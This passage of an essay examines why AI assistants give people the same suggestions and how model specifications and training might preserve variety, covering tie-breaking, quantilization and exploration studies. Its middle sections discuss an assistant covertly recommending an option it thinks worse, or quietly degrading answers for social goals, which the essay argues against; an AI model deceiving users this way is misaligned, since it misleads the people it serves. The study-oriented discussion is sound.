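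Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Timing Matters*, tested something closer to this with 60 people, who listed arguments for a claim about health. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, while the other half first had to write at least three arguments of their own. Those who started alone produced arguments that overlapped less with the AI's (0.65 versus 0.90 on the researchers' measure), felt more strongly that the result was their own (5.0 versus 4.0 on a seven-point scale), and took about two minutes longer. The lower overlap is partly built into the design, since they wrote three arguments before seeing any from the AI. Each person's arguments were no more varied than those of people who had GPT-4 from the start, and the study didn't compare arguments between people.

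People can also start with their own idea and lose it once the AI begins to help. Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, asked 486 people for new uses for car parts such as cameras and sensors. In three of the five groups, participants first wrote a short idea, and GPT-4.1 then rewrote it, offered suggestions, or responded with analogies and questions. Of the other two groups, one used an ordinary chatbot and one had no AI. Innovation staff at a car manufacturer rated the results.

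| | Quality | Variety between people | Ownership (1–7) | Mental effort (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.68 | 0.343 | 6.11 | 57 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 2.70 | 0.378 | 4.99 | 50 |
| AI rewrites | 3.11 | 0.309 | 5.03 | 41 |
| AI suggests | 2.78 | 0.333 | 5.24 | 58 |
| AI asks questions | 2.96 | 0.379 | 5.71 | 60 |

Rewriting produced the best ideas but also the most uniform ones, even though everyone in that group started with their own idea. Questions improved quality nearly as much and kept the ideas varied, but people had to think harder. In a second experiment, 640 people proposed products for students. Questions again improved quality and led to more varied ideas than having the AI rewrite them in one step. But this time the ideas were less varied than those of people using an ordinary chatbot, so questions aren't always the best way to protect variety.

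Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, examined where a person's contribution matters most when AI does the rest. Each story went through a chain of contributors who planned it, wrote it, and then twice reviewed and revised it. Some chains were all people, some were all GPT-4 Turbo, and in the rest people did one of the four jobs and GPT-4 Turbo did the others.

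Stories written by people alone differed from other stories on the same prompt by an average of 0.53, compared with 0.19 for stories written by AI alone. When a person contributed only the plan, the average was 0.36, which recovered roughly half of the lost variety. It was 0.40 when people revised the story, 0.28 when a person wrote the draft, and 0.21 when people gave feedback. A human plan seems to survive because the AI mostly rewords and elaborates on what it receives without changing the plot.

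Li and colleagues conclude that human planning preserves the AI's level of creativity, as rated by other participants. This is less certain than the result for variety because, with about 24 chains per condition, the final stories with human plans didn't differ significantly in creativity from either the all-AI stories or the lower-rated all-human stories.

An assistant can also wait too long to help. In *Too Late to Prune*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave 148 teams of three students 15 minutes to collect ideas for a product, 15 minutes to choose and develop the best ones, and 10 minutes to check the result. Some teams had an AI assistant only while collecting ideas, and others only while choosing. Experts rated the early group 4.88 on average, the late group 4.52, and teams without AI 4.39. The late group gained only about a quarter as much from the assistant as the early group did.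 Teams with the assistant throughout did as well as the early group.

The early teams had about 20 ideas to choose from, while the late teams had about four. Only 11% of the ideas the late teams had written down before they had the AI reappeared in their submissions, compared with 32% for teams without AI. The late teams often asked the assistant for new ideas instead, when they had little time left to compare them.

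In Qin and colleagues' study, participants got help while they were still adding arguments, which may be why the delay harmed them less. An assistant should therefore ask its question at the start and help while the person is still comparing options. One question is probably enough, and people should be free to skip it.

Insisting that users give an answer would be hardest on those who struggle to come up with ideas. Dong and Yakura found that AI-supplied ideas helped the weakest metaphors more than the best ones. Among non-native writers, ratings for novelty and surprise rose only in about the bottom fifth.

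### Letting chance break near-ties

Suppose an assistant scores four names for a family at 82, 81, 81 and 80 out of 100, but its scores shift by three points each time it rescores them. These differences give it almost no reason to prefer one name, yet an assistant that always picks the top score could give a thousand similar families the same name. If it picks one of the four at random, each name goes to about 250 families, and the effective number of options rises from one to four.

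By the assistant's own scores, this gives each family a name that is one point worse than the top choice on average, and two points worse at most. The true difference is probably smaller, because luck usually accounts for part of the top score in a noisy ranking. But the assistant needs some idea of how noisy its scores are. If it treats 82 and 70 as a tie, some families get a clearly worse name.

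People also have to be willing to accept the pick. *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* (2026) finds that when the best options are tied, no policy can get people to explore if they follow advice only when it is the single reasonable choice, but efficient exploration is possible if they follow any reasonable advice. The assistant can say openly that several names looked equally good and that it chose one at random.

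### Quantilization

Choosing at random from the best options also has a history in AI safety, where it serves a different purpose. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI, proposed *quantilization* in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the method. You start with a list of options and the probability that a trusted source, such as a typical person, would choose each one. You rank the options by how well they serve the goal, keep the top fraction q, and choose among those at random:

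chance of picking option a = p(a) / q if a is in the top fraction, and 0 otherwise

Here p(a) is the probability that the trusted source would pick a. No option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted source, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times what that source would cause.

Suppose an AI books flights from a list of 100 itineraries, and a human travel agent would be equally likely to choose any of them. The AI ranks them by price and travel time, ignoring missed connections. The top itinerary has a 15-minute connection that the traveller will miss, at a cost of £1,000. The other 99 are fine.

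| Method | Chance of the bad itinerary | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Always pick the top one | 100% | £1,000 |
| Pick at random from the top ten | 10% | £100 |
| Pick like the travel agent | 1% | £10 |

The top-ten rule has a q of 0.1, so its expected harm can be at most ten times the travel agent's, and here it reaches that limit. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes the same point with a heap of apples, one of which is rotten. A random pick is very likely safe, but a search for the apple that scores best on a flawed test might find the rotten one. According to *when to use quantilization*, no other method scores higher on the stated goal under a fixed limit on how much more likely any option can become.

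Taylor's aim was to limit the harm from a badly specified goal. MIRI's examples include an AI that makes money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. The method would also spread a thousand travellers across ten itineraries instead of one, but this is a side effect. It may be small, because if the trusted source nearly always picks the same few options, so will the quantilizer. The method is safer because it avoids things that people rarely do, but exploration sometimes requires doing those things.

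It also protects a crowd less well than it protects one person. About 100 of the thousand travellers would still miss their connection. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, doubts that limiting how hard an AI optimizes improves safety enough to justify making the AI worse at planning and at carrying out its plans.

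### Offering a coin toss

A person can ignore a coin toss, as more than a third of the respondents in Levitt's study did, so the decision remains theirs. A toss is most useful when two options are close and further thought isn't helping. If you have spent twenty minutes choosing between two films, the time you could still lose probably matters more than the difference between them. You may also learn what you want by noticing that the result disappoints you.

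Some people are undecided because they lack information. Someone choosing between two jobs may not have compared the pensions, and an assistant should help with that comparison before suggesting a coin flip. It also shouldn't suggest a coin flip when one of the options could be dangerous, such as going back to a violent partner.

How much variety a random choice preserves depends on who supplies the options. Tossing a coin keeps most of the variety when a thousand people each bring their own pair of names, but if the assistant gives them all the same pair, the effective number of options can't exceed two.

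### Giving worse advice so that someone explores

Suppose the assistant thinks restaurant A is the better bet, but recommends B to a few visitors to find out whether it is excellent. Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis (2015), in *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration*, describe policies for doing this under which each person does at least as well on average by following the recommendation as by ignoring it, given what that person knows. They regard this as a guarantee of fairness.

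But the adviser knows that nobody has tried B, so it expects this visitor to have a worse dinner there than at A. The visitor goes only because they don't know they are the first. If the adviser were completely honest and labelled the recommendation as a trial, a visitor who cared only about tonight's dinner would eat at A.

A general notice, such as "we sometimes recommend places we know little about", is a compromise that discloses the policy without identifying which recommendations are trials. The theory still works if people understand the notice, but in practice few people read such notices. Users can also ask a chatbot, unlike a navigation app, "Is that really your top choice?" If the recommendation is a trial, the chatbot has to either lie or say no, and a user who hears no will probably go to A.

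Users also have to trust the adviser's aims. Mansour and colleagues point out that a planner might want to learn which options are the worst, perhaps so that legislators can ban them, and that their method could get people to try those options in detail. A user who knew only that the assistant "sometimes explores" couldn't tell whether it was looking for the worst options or for better restaurants.

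### Who pays for the experiment?

Even with full disclosure, the first person to try B gets a dinner that is worse by 0.12 on average, and the benefit goes to everyone else. *Evaluating Online Bandit Exploration In Large-Scale Recommender System* (2023) describes a real system with the same problem. The version that explores performs worse at first, while the ordinary version benefits from that exploration because both learn from the same data.

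The best reply is that an assistant that answers everyone is setting a policy, even if it always recommends A. Under that policy, nobody finds out whether B is excellent. All thousand visitors should prefer a policy that explores if they choose before knowing their place in line.

This reply is convincing when the losses are small and everyone is equally likely to be the explorer. In practice, the same people might explore repeatedly. A rule that favors uncertain options would run most of its trials on the people it has the least data on, such as those in small towns with few reviews. The reply also fails if the assistant gets no feedback on the dinner, as is usual for a chatbot.

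*Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (2021) studies how to divide the burden of exploration fairly between groups. It uses the mathematician John Nash's solution to bargaining problems, which picks the plan with the largest product of the groups' gains. Suppose one plan gives two groups gains of 10 and 0, and another gives them 5 and 4. The rule picks the second plan because 5 × 4 is more than 10 × 0, even though the total gain is smaller.

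Another option is to pay explorers, and *Fairness Incentives for Myopic Agents* (2017) describes earlier research on how much this would cost. In the restaurant example, a voucher worth slightly more than 0.12 makes B the better choice even for a visitor who knows that it is a trial, so the trial doesn't need to be secret. The voucher costs far less than the roughly 120 that the other 999 visitors gain between them.

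Mansour and colleagues object that discounts attract people who care more about price, whose opinions may differ from everyone else's, and that a discount doesn't fully make up for a bad meal. Both points are fair, but a slightly unrepresentative sample seems better than one made up of people who don't know they are in it.

### Holding back for a person's own good

An assistant might also withhold an answer to make the person think, which is different from exploring on other people's behalf. The natural objection is that withholding an answer is paternalistic. Adults can decide for themselves how much effort a task deserves, and someone who wants a quick name for a Wi-Fi network doesn't need to practice being creative.

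However, working without help sometimes serves a person's own aims. Huang and colleagues cite an experiment in high school mathematics in which unrestricted access to AI harmed learning, but guardrails largely prevented the harm. People may also want to feel that the work is theirs. A participant in Qin and colleagues' study, who had used AI from the start, said its speed "devalues the time that goes into my own thought process".

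This supports holding back the best answer from a student who wants to learn algebra, or from someone who wants to write their own wedding speech. It doesn't apply to people who only want the result, and an assistant can usually find out what someone wants by asking. It also doesn't justify holding back to make society more varied, because that is not the user's aim. Someone who asks for a hint and then changes their mind should get the full answer.

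### How clinical trials justify randomization

In medicine, law and safety, a bad recommendation can do harm that later benefits can't undo. Suppose an assistant recommended a drug to ten people with a serious infection, expecting it to cure 70% of them, when the standard drug cures 90%. On average, two more people would remain ill. Someone who follows an untested legal strategy might lose the right to appeal.

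The assistant can't always tell which questions are dangerous, either. A visitor with a severe nut allergy may ask where to eat without mentioning it, and B has no record of handling allergies.

Yet doctors do assign treatments at random in clinical trials, and most people accept this. They accept it under conditions that a chatbot giving secretly worse advice doesn't meet:

- Experts are genuinely uncertain which treatment is better, a state that ethicists call *clinical equipoise*.
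- Patients know that chance will decide their treatment, agree to this in advance and can withdraw.
- An independent committee reviews the plan.
- Researchers record the results, and they can stop the trial early if one treatment proves clearly better.

Choosing at random between near-ties satisfies the condition of genuine uncertainty, but recommending B when the assistant believes A is better does not. Trials may also withhold some information from participants, such as interim results, and Mansour and colleagues mention medical trials as a field where giving people only a recommendation is allowed and even encouraged. But trial participants have agreed to take part.

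Some medical research doesn't require equipoise. In early safety trials, for example, healthy volunteers take a new drug that can't improve their health. They know this and usually receive payment. This suggests that an assistant could ask people to accept a slightly worse option for the benefit of others, as long as it asks openly and the risk is small.

Users could consent in advance through a setting such as "sometimes suggest restaurants that few people have tried". This would answer the objection that exploration is deceptive, and most of the objection about who bears the burden. One user in a hundred would be enough, since ten explorers were enough for a thousand visitors in the earlier example.

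Relying on consent has limits, though. Volunteers tend to be adventurous, so their opinion of B may not match everyone else's. A person can't agree on behalf of the friends they take to dinner, or of a child who will have to live with an experimental name. And someone who ticks a box about restaurants hasn't agreed to experiments with their medication. In high-stakes fields, anyone who wants to compare treatments should run a proper trial.

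### Could AI do the exploring instead?

AI can sometimes test the options itself, so that fewer people have to explore. An assistant that doesn't know which of two programs runs faster can run both, and no user has to put up with the slower one. But people still have to try some options themselves, because an assistant can't eat at restaurant B or live with the name Elowen for five years.

An assistant could simulate people who do these things, but simulated people have so far been too alike. Dong and Yakura simulated each writer in their metaphor experiment, using details such as age, education and native language, and gave the simulated writers the same tasks. With the best of three models, the simulated writers' metaphors were only about 75% as varied as those by people writing without AI. Having some of the simulated writers use their native languages helped, but their metaphors were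 still less varied than even those by people who had used AI for ideas. Raising GPT-4o mini's temperature to 2 brought it closer to human variety, but about one word in seven was gibberish. Newer models may do better, and short metaphors are only one test.

AI judges can also miss what matters to people. Huang and colleagues had ten language models from five families score the same product proposals as the human experts. The models' scores showed a benefit from access to AI but none from having it early, whereas the experts' scores for early and late access differed by 0.59 standard deviations. A company that relied on AI judges would therefore have found no drawback to making people wait.

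An assistant can also collect reports from people who tried something for their own reasons, like the visitor who goes to B for the spicy food. In *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation*, Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018) describe exploration as a burden that future users impose on the current one, and ask when a system can avoid it. Under certain conditions, if users are varied enough, the system can recommend whatever looks best for each of them and still learn what it needs to know.

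An assistant could collect such reports by asking a returning user how dinner was, or whether people keep misspelling their child's name. It would need permission to share the answers, and people with strong opinions might be more likely to reply. But the assistant would get feedback that chatbots usually lack, without giving anyone worse advice.

Pooling people's reports works less well once their choices have converged, because they all report on the same few options. If nobody has tried B, the assistant can still recommend A, mention that B has just opened and has no reviews, and ask anyone who goes there to say how it was.

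## How could the behaviour be written into a model's specification?

OpenAI's *Model Spec* and Anthropic's *constitution* are public documents that describe how each company wants its models to behave. A clause on variety could fit into either, as long as it directs the model to serve the person asking and doesn't give it a separate goal of making society more diverse.

Companies use model specifications during post-training. According to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026), Anthropic uses its constitution to produce synthetic training data and to rank responses. For example, one model might write two replies to a request for baby names, and another might judge which fits the constitution better. Training would then make replies like the better one more likely.

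The documents also specify whose instructions count once the model is in use. A company that builds a product on the model, which Anthropic calls an *operator*, can change many of the defaults, and users can change some of the rest.

A model doesn't always behave as its specification describes. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests that measure how well OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) reports that newer models follow it more closely but still not fully. It gives several reasons, including that training can't cover every situation and that a model may learn to give the right answers for the wrong reasons. After writing a clause, the company therefore still has to train the model to follow it.

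### What Anthropic's constitution already implies

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for "a word that means happy". The user may want several options, so replying with one word could mean taking the request too literally. The same reasoning supports giving a parent ten baby names instead of one. It doesn't support giving different parents different names, because it concerns only what each person wants, and a thousand parents could all be content with the same ten.

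Claude can also read a request too liberally. Askell and colleagues point out that someone who wants their essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed. Claude Haiku made this kind of mistake when it changed a student's conclusion about self-driving cars while correcting the grammar. If Claude followed the existing guidance more closely, that would already protect some of the variety in people's opinions.

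Askell and colleagues accept any reliance on AI that a person would endorse on reflection. A user who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but the situation is different if they have said they want to improve. By this standard, Claude could first ask for a parent's own ideas if the parent wants to invent a name, but should just give a list to a parent who wants one.

Anthropic also suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response that works best as a policy. This exercise is mainly meant for requests that a few people might misuse. If Claude imagined a thousand expectant parents, it might notice that a name that suits each of them is a poor suggestion if they all receive it. The exercise normally leads to a single response, but the best policy here is to give different parents different responses.

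In the constitution, Anthropic comes closest to addressing homogenization when it asks Claude to respect people's *epistemic autonomy*, meaning their ability to reason and reach their own conclusions, and to be wary of flattening the world's diversity. It isn't obvious what these general values require in an ordinary conversation. For example, a model could describe a dozen religions fairly and still name the heroine of every story Elara.

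Anthropic's more specific rule against secretly withholding effort seems to rule out recommending restaurant B as the best choice when Claude thinks A is better. Claude could still ask for the user's own ideas first, since it would do so openly.

### What OpenAI's Model Spec already implies

OpenAI (2025) told its models, in the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, to pursue only goals that follow from their instructions. They could consider the company's aim of benefiting humanity when interpreting a principle, but should never act directly on that aim unless explicitly told to. OpenAI later explained that this is the company's goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". If models decided which instructions to obey based on a view of what is good for society, the company would be settling moral questions on a very large scale.

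OpenAI kept this position when it revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a warning that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides what someone "really" wants, or "what future society should choose". An assistant would be doing this if it withheld the name Elara from a family because it thought society already had enough Elaras.

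But the company can consider social effects when it writes the defaults, since every default has them, including one that gives everybody the same top answer. If OpenAI made variety the default for baby names, the model would only have to follow a published instruction, and any user could ask for something else. This moves the social goal from the model to the company, which some people may find no better. But outsiders can read and criticize a published default, whereas they can't see a judgement that a model makes privately.

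OpenAI has already written at least one default with scale in mind. In the 2025 edition of its model specification, OpenAI told models not to avoid topics in ways that, "if repeated at scale", might shut some viewpoints out of public life. The concern about names is similar but much less serious.

The same edition contains a possible argument for breaking ties in favour of variety. OpenAI told models to assume, without evidence to the contrary, that users have a weak preference for the general flourishing of humanity. On this assumption, a parent who likes the names Otto and Marcus equally might slightly prefer the one less common among other children. The argument works only for ties, because models may never use these assumptions to override anyone's instructions.

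OpenAI's rule against steering users with an agenda also allows variety. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes models that help users make their own best decisions without steering them in this way. Under this rule, a model can list six good restaurants, but it can't design the list to send people to struggling ones. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a similar principle in the current edition, where supporting human agency includes strengthening people's ability to choose for themselves.

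The 2025 guidance favoured original ideas over generic ones in brainstorming, but allowed predictable answers where the task called for them. The 2026 revision removed much of the detailed guidance on style. Mowshowitz notes that it also removed a section telling models to be curious, and objects that curiosity is more than a matter of style. The company could remove a clause on variety too if it regarded the clause as advice about style.

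### A draft clause

The following clause would fit within these limits:

> When several answers are about equally good by the person's own criteria, and a poor choice would do little harm or be easy to reverse, offer a few that differ in ways the person would care about. Don't give everyone the same first suggestion; choose among the answers with a random draw if you can make one. When one answer is clearly better, or a mistake could do serious or lasting harm, give the best answer first and say how sure you are. Never present an answer as the best, or as equally good, if you believe otherwise. If you chose at random, say so briefly. Tell anyone who asks which answer you think is best. Users may ask for one answer, more variety or a random pick. Operators may set the number of options, or have you withhold answers for teaching if you tell the user you're doing so, but they may not have you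 misrepresent which answer you think is best.

Options count as equally good only "by the person's own criteria". If a parent wants a rare name, a common one isn't equally good for them, however pleasant it sounds. The assistant also can't treat two savings accounts as equal just because it would like people's savings to be more varied.

Defining when answers are "about equally good" is harder. An assistant could try to identify something the person wants that only one option provides. If it can't, it has little reason to prefer that option. This is a better test than ranking the same options several times and treating them as equal if the winner keeps changing, because a model may pick the same option every time out of habit, as Claude Opus 4.5 did with the name Marcus, which is no better than many others.

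The disclosure can be short. An assistant might say, "There are lots of good names that fit, so I picked these six at random."

The clause lets operators withhold answers because some products need this. The 2025 Model Spec gives the example of an algebra tutor whose operator has told it to give hints but no solutions. When a student tells the tutor to ignore its instructions and solve the problem, it keeps giving hints. This seems reasonable in an app meant to help students learn. A general assistant would have much less reason to refuse.

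Part of the clause depends on software outside the model. OpenAI notes that the Model Spec describes the model, not the entire product, which also includes features such as memory. The company would have to give the model a tool for random draws, or a list of overused names.

### Trying the clause on six requests

The table shows how the clause would apply to six requests:

| Request | What the assistant would do | Is the verdict clear? |
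|---|---|---|
| A baby name | Offer several names, and different ones to different parents | Yes |
| A drug dose | Give the correct dose first and mention any doubt | Yes |
| A thesis topic | Offer several topics or recommend the best one | No |
| A restaurant | Offer several if they are about equal, and otherwise put the best first | Usually |
| Whether to leave a job | Help the person decide, perhaps without a recommendation | No |
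| A bug fix | Give one fix that works | Yes |

The clause doesn't require the best answer first when parents ask for a baby name, because they can think about a suggestion before they use it, and choosing one good name over another does no serious harm. Someone might still read the clause as requiring it, since parents can't easily change a name after several years. An example attached to the clause would remove the doubt.

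For the drug dose, the assistant should give everyone in the same medical situation the same answer. If the safe dose depends on weight or kidney function, answers should differ only for those reasons. The assistant may need to ask about these before it answers.

A thesis topic meets the first condition for variety, because many topics may suit a student about equally well. Whether it meets the second depends on the thesis, since a poor topic does little harm in a three-month undergraduate project but can waste years of a doctorate. The assistant could suggest several topics and then say which looks most feasible, but the clause doesn't clearly require this.

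Originality is usually one of a student's own criteria, so a topic becomes less suitable if the assistant has suggested it to fifty other students. The assistant can't check this within a single conversation, but it should at least warn the student that others may have received the same idea, and suggest searching for recent work on it.

An assistant that knows enough about the person should recommend restaurant A if it looks like a better choice than the untested B. If three restaurants seem equally good, it can offer all three, or pick one at random for someone who doesn't want to choose. If the person has a severe nut allergy, the second paragraph of the clause applies, and the assistant should put the safest restaurant first.

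Whether to **leave a job** is the hardest of the six. A mistake could do lasting harm, so the assistant should give the best answer first, but it may not have one, because the answer could depend on how much the person values security or on things they haven't mentioned. The clause needs another sentence, such as "If the answer depends mainly on what the person values, help them compare the options before you recommend one." Suggesting varied options could still help in that comparison, because someone choosing between staying and quitting may not have considered asking for different duties or looking for another job while keeping this one.

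Even with the extra sentence, it isn't clear whether the assistant should mention evidence like Levitt's, which suggests that undecided people tend to be happier after making a change. Leaving it out would deprive the person of relevant information, but mentioning it to everyone could push many people in the same direction based on one imprecise study of volunteers. The assistant could mention the study and its limits, although a different assistant following the same clause might reasonably leave it out.

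The bug fix shows why the clause refers to differences "the person would care about". A bug may have three equally good fixes, and programmers can usually undo a bad one. Without that phrase, the assistant might offer all three to somebody who only wants the program to work. It would be more useful to point out other bugs without necessarily fixing them, as Askell and colleagues suggest.

Only some of these cases would make good examples in a specification. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's Model Spec have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The drug dose case has the same problem, since almost any sensible policy gets it right. The thesis and job cases would be more useful, but the company would first have to decide what it wants the model to do in them.

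### A rule, a value or a setting?

A company could replace the clause with a simple rule, such as "Always offer five options when someone asks for a suggestion." Users would know what to expect, and the company could easily check whether the model complied. But people who wanted one answer would get five, and if all thousand parents got the same five names, the rule would add little diversity.

Strict rules may also teach a model more than the company intended. Askell and colleagues worry that a model trained always to recommend professional help, even when this isn't in the person's interest, might come to see itself as caring more about protecting itself than about helping. Similarly, a model trained always to list five options might learn to avoid committing to an answer, even when a question has a clear one.

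The opposite approach is to state a general value, such as "Care about the diversity of human choices", and leave the rest to the model's judgement. This could work in situations nobody anticipated. A capable model would presumably realize that it shouldn't vary drug doses. But it would have to decide how much diversity is worth, and it might make a user's answer slightly worse to benefit society without telling them. The company would also struggle to detect this, because a single reply can look reasonable.

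A user-controlled setting avoids that problem, because people choose whether they want unusual suggestions. It is the best option when an unusual choice could easily turn out badly, as with a restaurant that nobody has reviewed. But a setting that is off by default does little for diversity between people unless many turn it on. Suppose the chance that two parents get the same name is 7.3%, and 5% of parents turn on a setting that gives each of them a name nobody else has. The chance falls only to about 6.6%, because the other 95% still get the usual names.

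The draft clause combines these approaches. Variety among equally good answers is a default, because the user loses almost nothing and it works only if most people get it. Honesty about which answer is best is a rule, because an operator might otherwise use variety as an excuse to promote what it wants to sell. Trying untested options could be a setting that is off by default.

OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec has levels of authority that would suit both the default and the rule. The default could be a *guideline*, which can be overridden by hints from the context as well as by explicit requests, so a user who wrote "just tell me which one" would get a single answer without having to find a setting. The ban on misrepresenting the best answer could be a *system*-level rule, which neither operators nor users can override.

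## Why do models repeat themselves, and can training change it?

A company could adopt the draft clause and still have a model that suggests Elara to everyone. Some answers are more common than others in the text a model learns from, and post-training usually makes the model even more likely to give them. Training can also weaken this tendency. In the most promising experiments, developers scored several answers to the same request together and gave more credit to good answers that differed from the rest.

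### How alike are the answers?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 26,000 real requests that have many acceptable answers. They gave 100 of these to more than 70 models, 50 times each, and compared the embeddings of the answers. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models was between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two versions of the model Qwen both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

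These scores exaggerate the problem, because pairs of answers with different ideas often score about 0.7 too. But Schaeffer and colleagues found that pairs in the original data scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so some of the repetition is real. They also had a model label what each metaphor compared time to. In their own sample from newer models, 80.5% of the answers mentioned a river.

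Time drew some of the least varied responses of the 12 topics tested, but people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. To know whether models are more repetitive than people, we need to give people the same task.

Wenger and Kenett gave 22 models and 102 people the same creativity tests, as Dolan (2026) describes in *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models*. They listed unusual uses for objects, wrote chains of associated words, and named ten nouns as unrelated to each other as possible. The typical model did about as well as the typical person or slightly better, but the models' answers were much more alike than the people's. Models from the same company were the most alike. In their preprint, *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), Wenger and Kenett caution that a few creativity tests can't show that models are uniform in all creative work.

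### Are newer models more alike?

Different companies' models seem to be giving more similar answers, though the size of the change depends on how it is measured. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. They measured the distance (one minus similarity) between answers from different companies' models. For lists of unusual uses, it fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest. For Jiang and colleagues' 100 requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (2026), which includes GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7, also found that models from different families had moved closer together.

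*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* compared five families of open models, using one release a year from 2024 to 2026. The distance between the families fell by 10% when measured with embeddings, but rose by 9.6% on a measure that matches answers sentence by sentence. The second measure correlated better with human judgements of meaning (0.61 compared with 0.42), although those judgements covered only 90 pairs of answers. Newer models may increasingly address the same themes while making different points about them.

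The trend within each model is clearer. How much models repeated themselves changed significantly on 22 measures, and it increased on 17 of them. This trend matters more for the thousand parents because they all asked the same model.

### Where the preference begins

People write "time is a river" far more often than "time is a sandwich", so a model trained to predict text gives "river" a higher probability than "sandwich" after "time is a". *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) looked for such preferences in base models, which have had no post-training.

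Researchers gave the base version of Llama 3.1 8B the start of a sentence, "Here is a metaphor about time: time is". The completions varied, comparing time to a rubber band and a worm, among other things. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, 87% of the completions compared time to a river. For two other base models, the most common comparison was to a thief, at 85% and 76%. The models had learned these common metaphors before any post-training, and a few words in the style of an assistant were enough to bring them out.

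Next, Fortier and colleagues trained the Llama model on about a thousand example conversations, including one metaphor for each of five topics. When the example used the metaphor the model already preferred, that metaphor appeared in 48% to 92% of its later answers, compared with 1% to 12% for the model's sixth choice when the example used that instead. The model didn't adopt metaphors about food at all. After one example comparing time to a sandwich, it still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers.

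The researchers conclude that example conversations can amplify a preference the model already has but not introduce a new one. Their results suggest a weaker conclusion, because the model learned a food metaphor from five to seven copies of it. The researchers also tested just one small model on one kind of task. Still, a company probably can't fix repetition by adding a handful of unusual answers to its training data.

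Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how much variety Olmo 3's answers lose at each stage of post-training. Olmo 3's developers publish a copy of the model after every stage. In the first stage, the model imitates example answers. In the second, it learns from pairs of answers, with one marked as better. In the third, *reinforcement learning*, it writes its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

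| Version of Olmo 3 | Imitation | Preferences | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Ordinary assistant | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The reasoning model imitated answers from only two other models, which probably explains its large early loss. The assistant's examples came from more sources. The two versions aren't fully independent, though, because the assistant's training started from a copy of the reasoning model.

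Fortier and colleagues trace the sameness to the base model, while Karouzos and colleagues emphasize the training examples. Both can be right, because a base model produces some answers most often but also produces many others, and the choice of training examples affects how many of those remain after training.

### How rewards sharpen a small preference

In many versions of post-training, people compare answers and a second model learns to predict their ratings, with its prediction used as the *reward*. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that such ratings favour typical text. In 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct, raters tended to give the higher overall score to the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability. The more typical answer may sometimes have been better in another way, such as clarity, but psychologists have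 long known that people like what is familiar and easy to read.

Training then raises the reward while penalizing the model for moving away from the base model. A number called β sets the weight of the penalty. The best solution to this problem has a simple form, which *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives:

trained probability ∝ base probability × exp(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", so one calculates the right-hand side for every answer and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose a base model has three names for a baby, raters like the first slightly better, and β is 0.1:

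| Name | Base probability | Reward | Base × exp(reward / β) | Trained probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elara | 0.40 | 1.0 | 8,811 | 83% |
| Otto | 0.35 | 0.8 | 1,043 | 10% |
| Elowen | 0.25 | 0.8 | 745 | 7% |

A difference of 0.2 in the reward more than doubles Elara's share. Dividing by β turns this into a difference of 2 in the exponent, which multiplies Elara's odds against each of the other names by e², or about 7.4. Elara's share would rise to only 50% with a β of 0.5, but to 97% with a β of 0.05.

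Typical answers gain even when raters see no difference in quality. Zhang and colleagues represent the raters' bias by adding α × ln(base probability) to the reward, where α is the strength of the bias. If the three names are equally good, the formula becomes:

trained probability ∝ (base probability)^(1 + α/β)

With an α of 0.5 and a β of 0.1, the exponent is 6. Elara's share rises from 40% to 66% and Elowen's falls from 25% to 4%, even though nobody thinks Elara is the better name.

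The penalty does little to protect rare answers. Hua and Raley (2026), in *Optimization Is Not All You Need*, point out that it penalizes a model heavily for adopting new answers but barely for dropping rare ones. With a β of 0.1, a model that stops using a name with a base probability of 1% incurs a penalty of about 0.001, while one that starts suggesting a name with a base probability of one in a million to half of all parents incurs about 0.62. In theory, no answer's probability ever reaches zero, but a name that comes up once in a million requests has effectively disappeared.

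### Why a higher temperature does little

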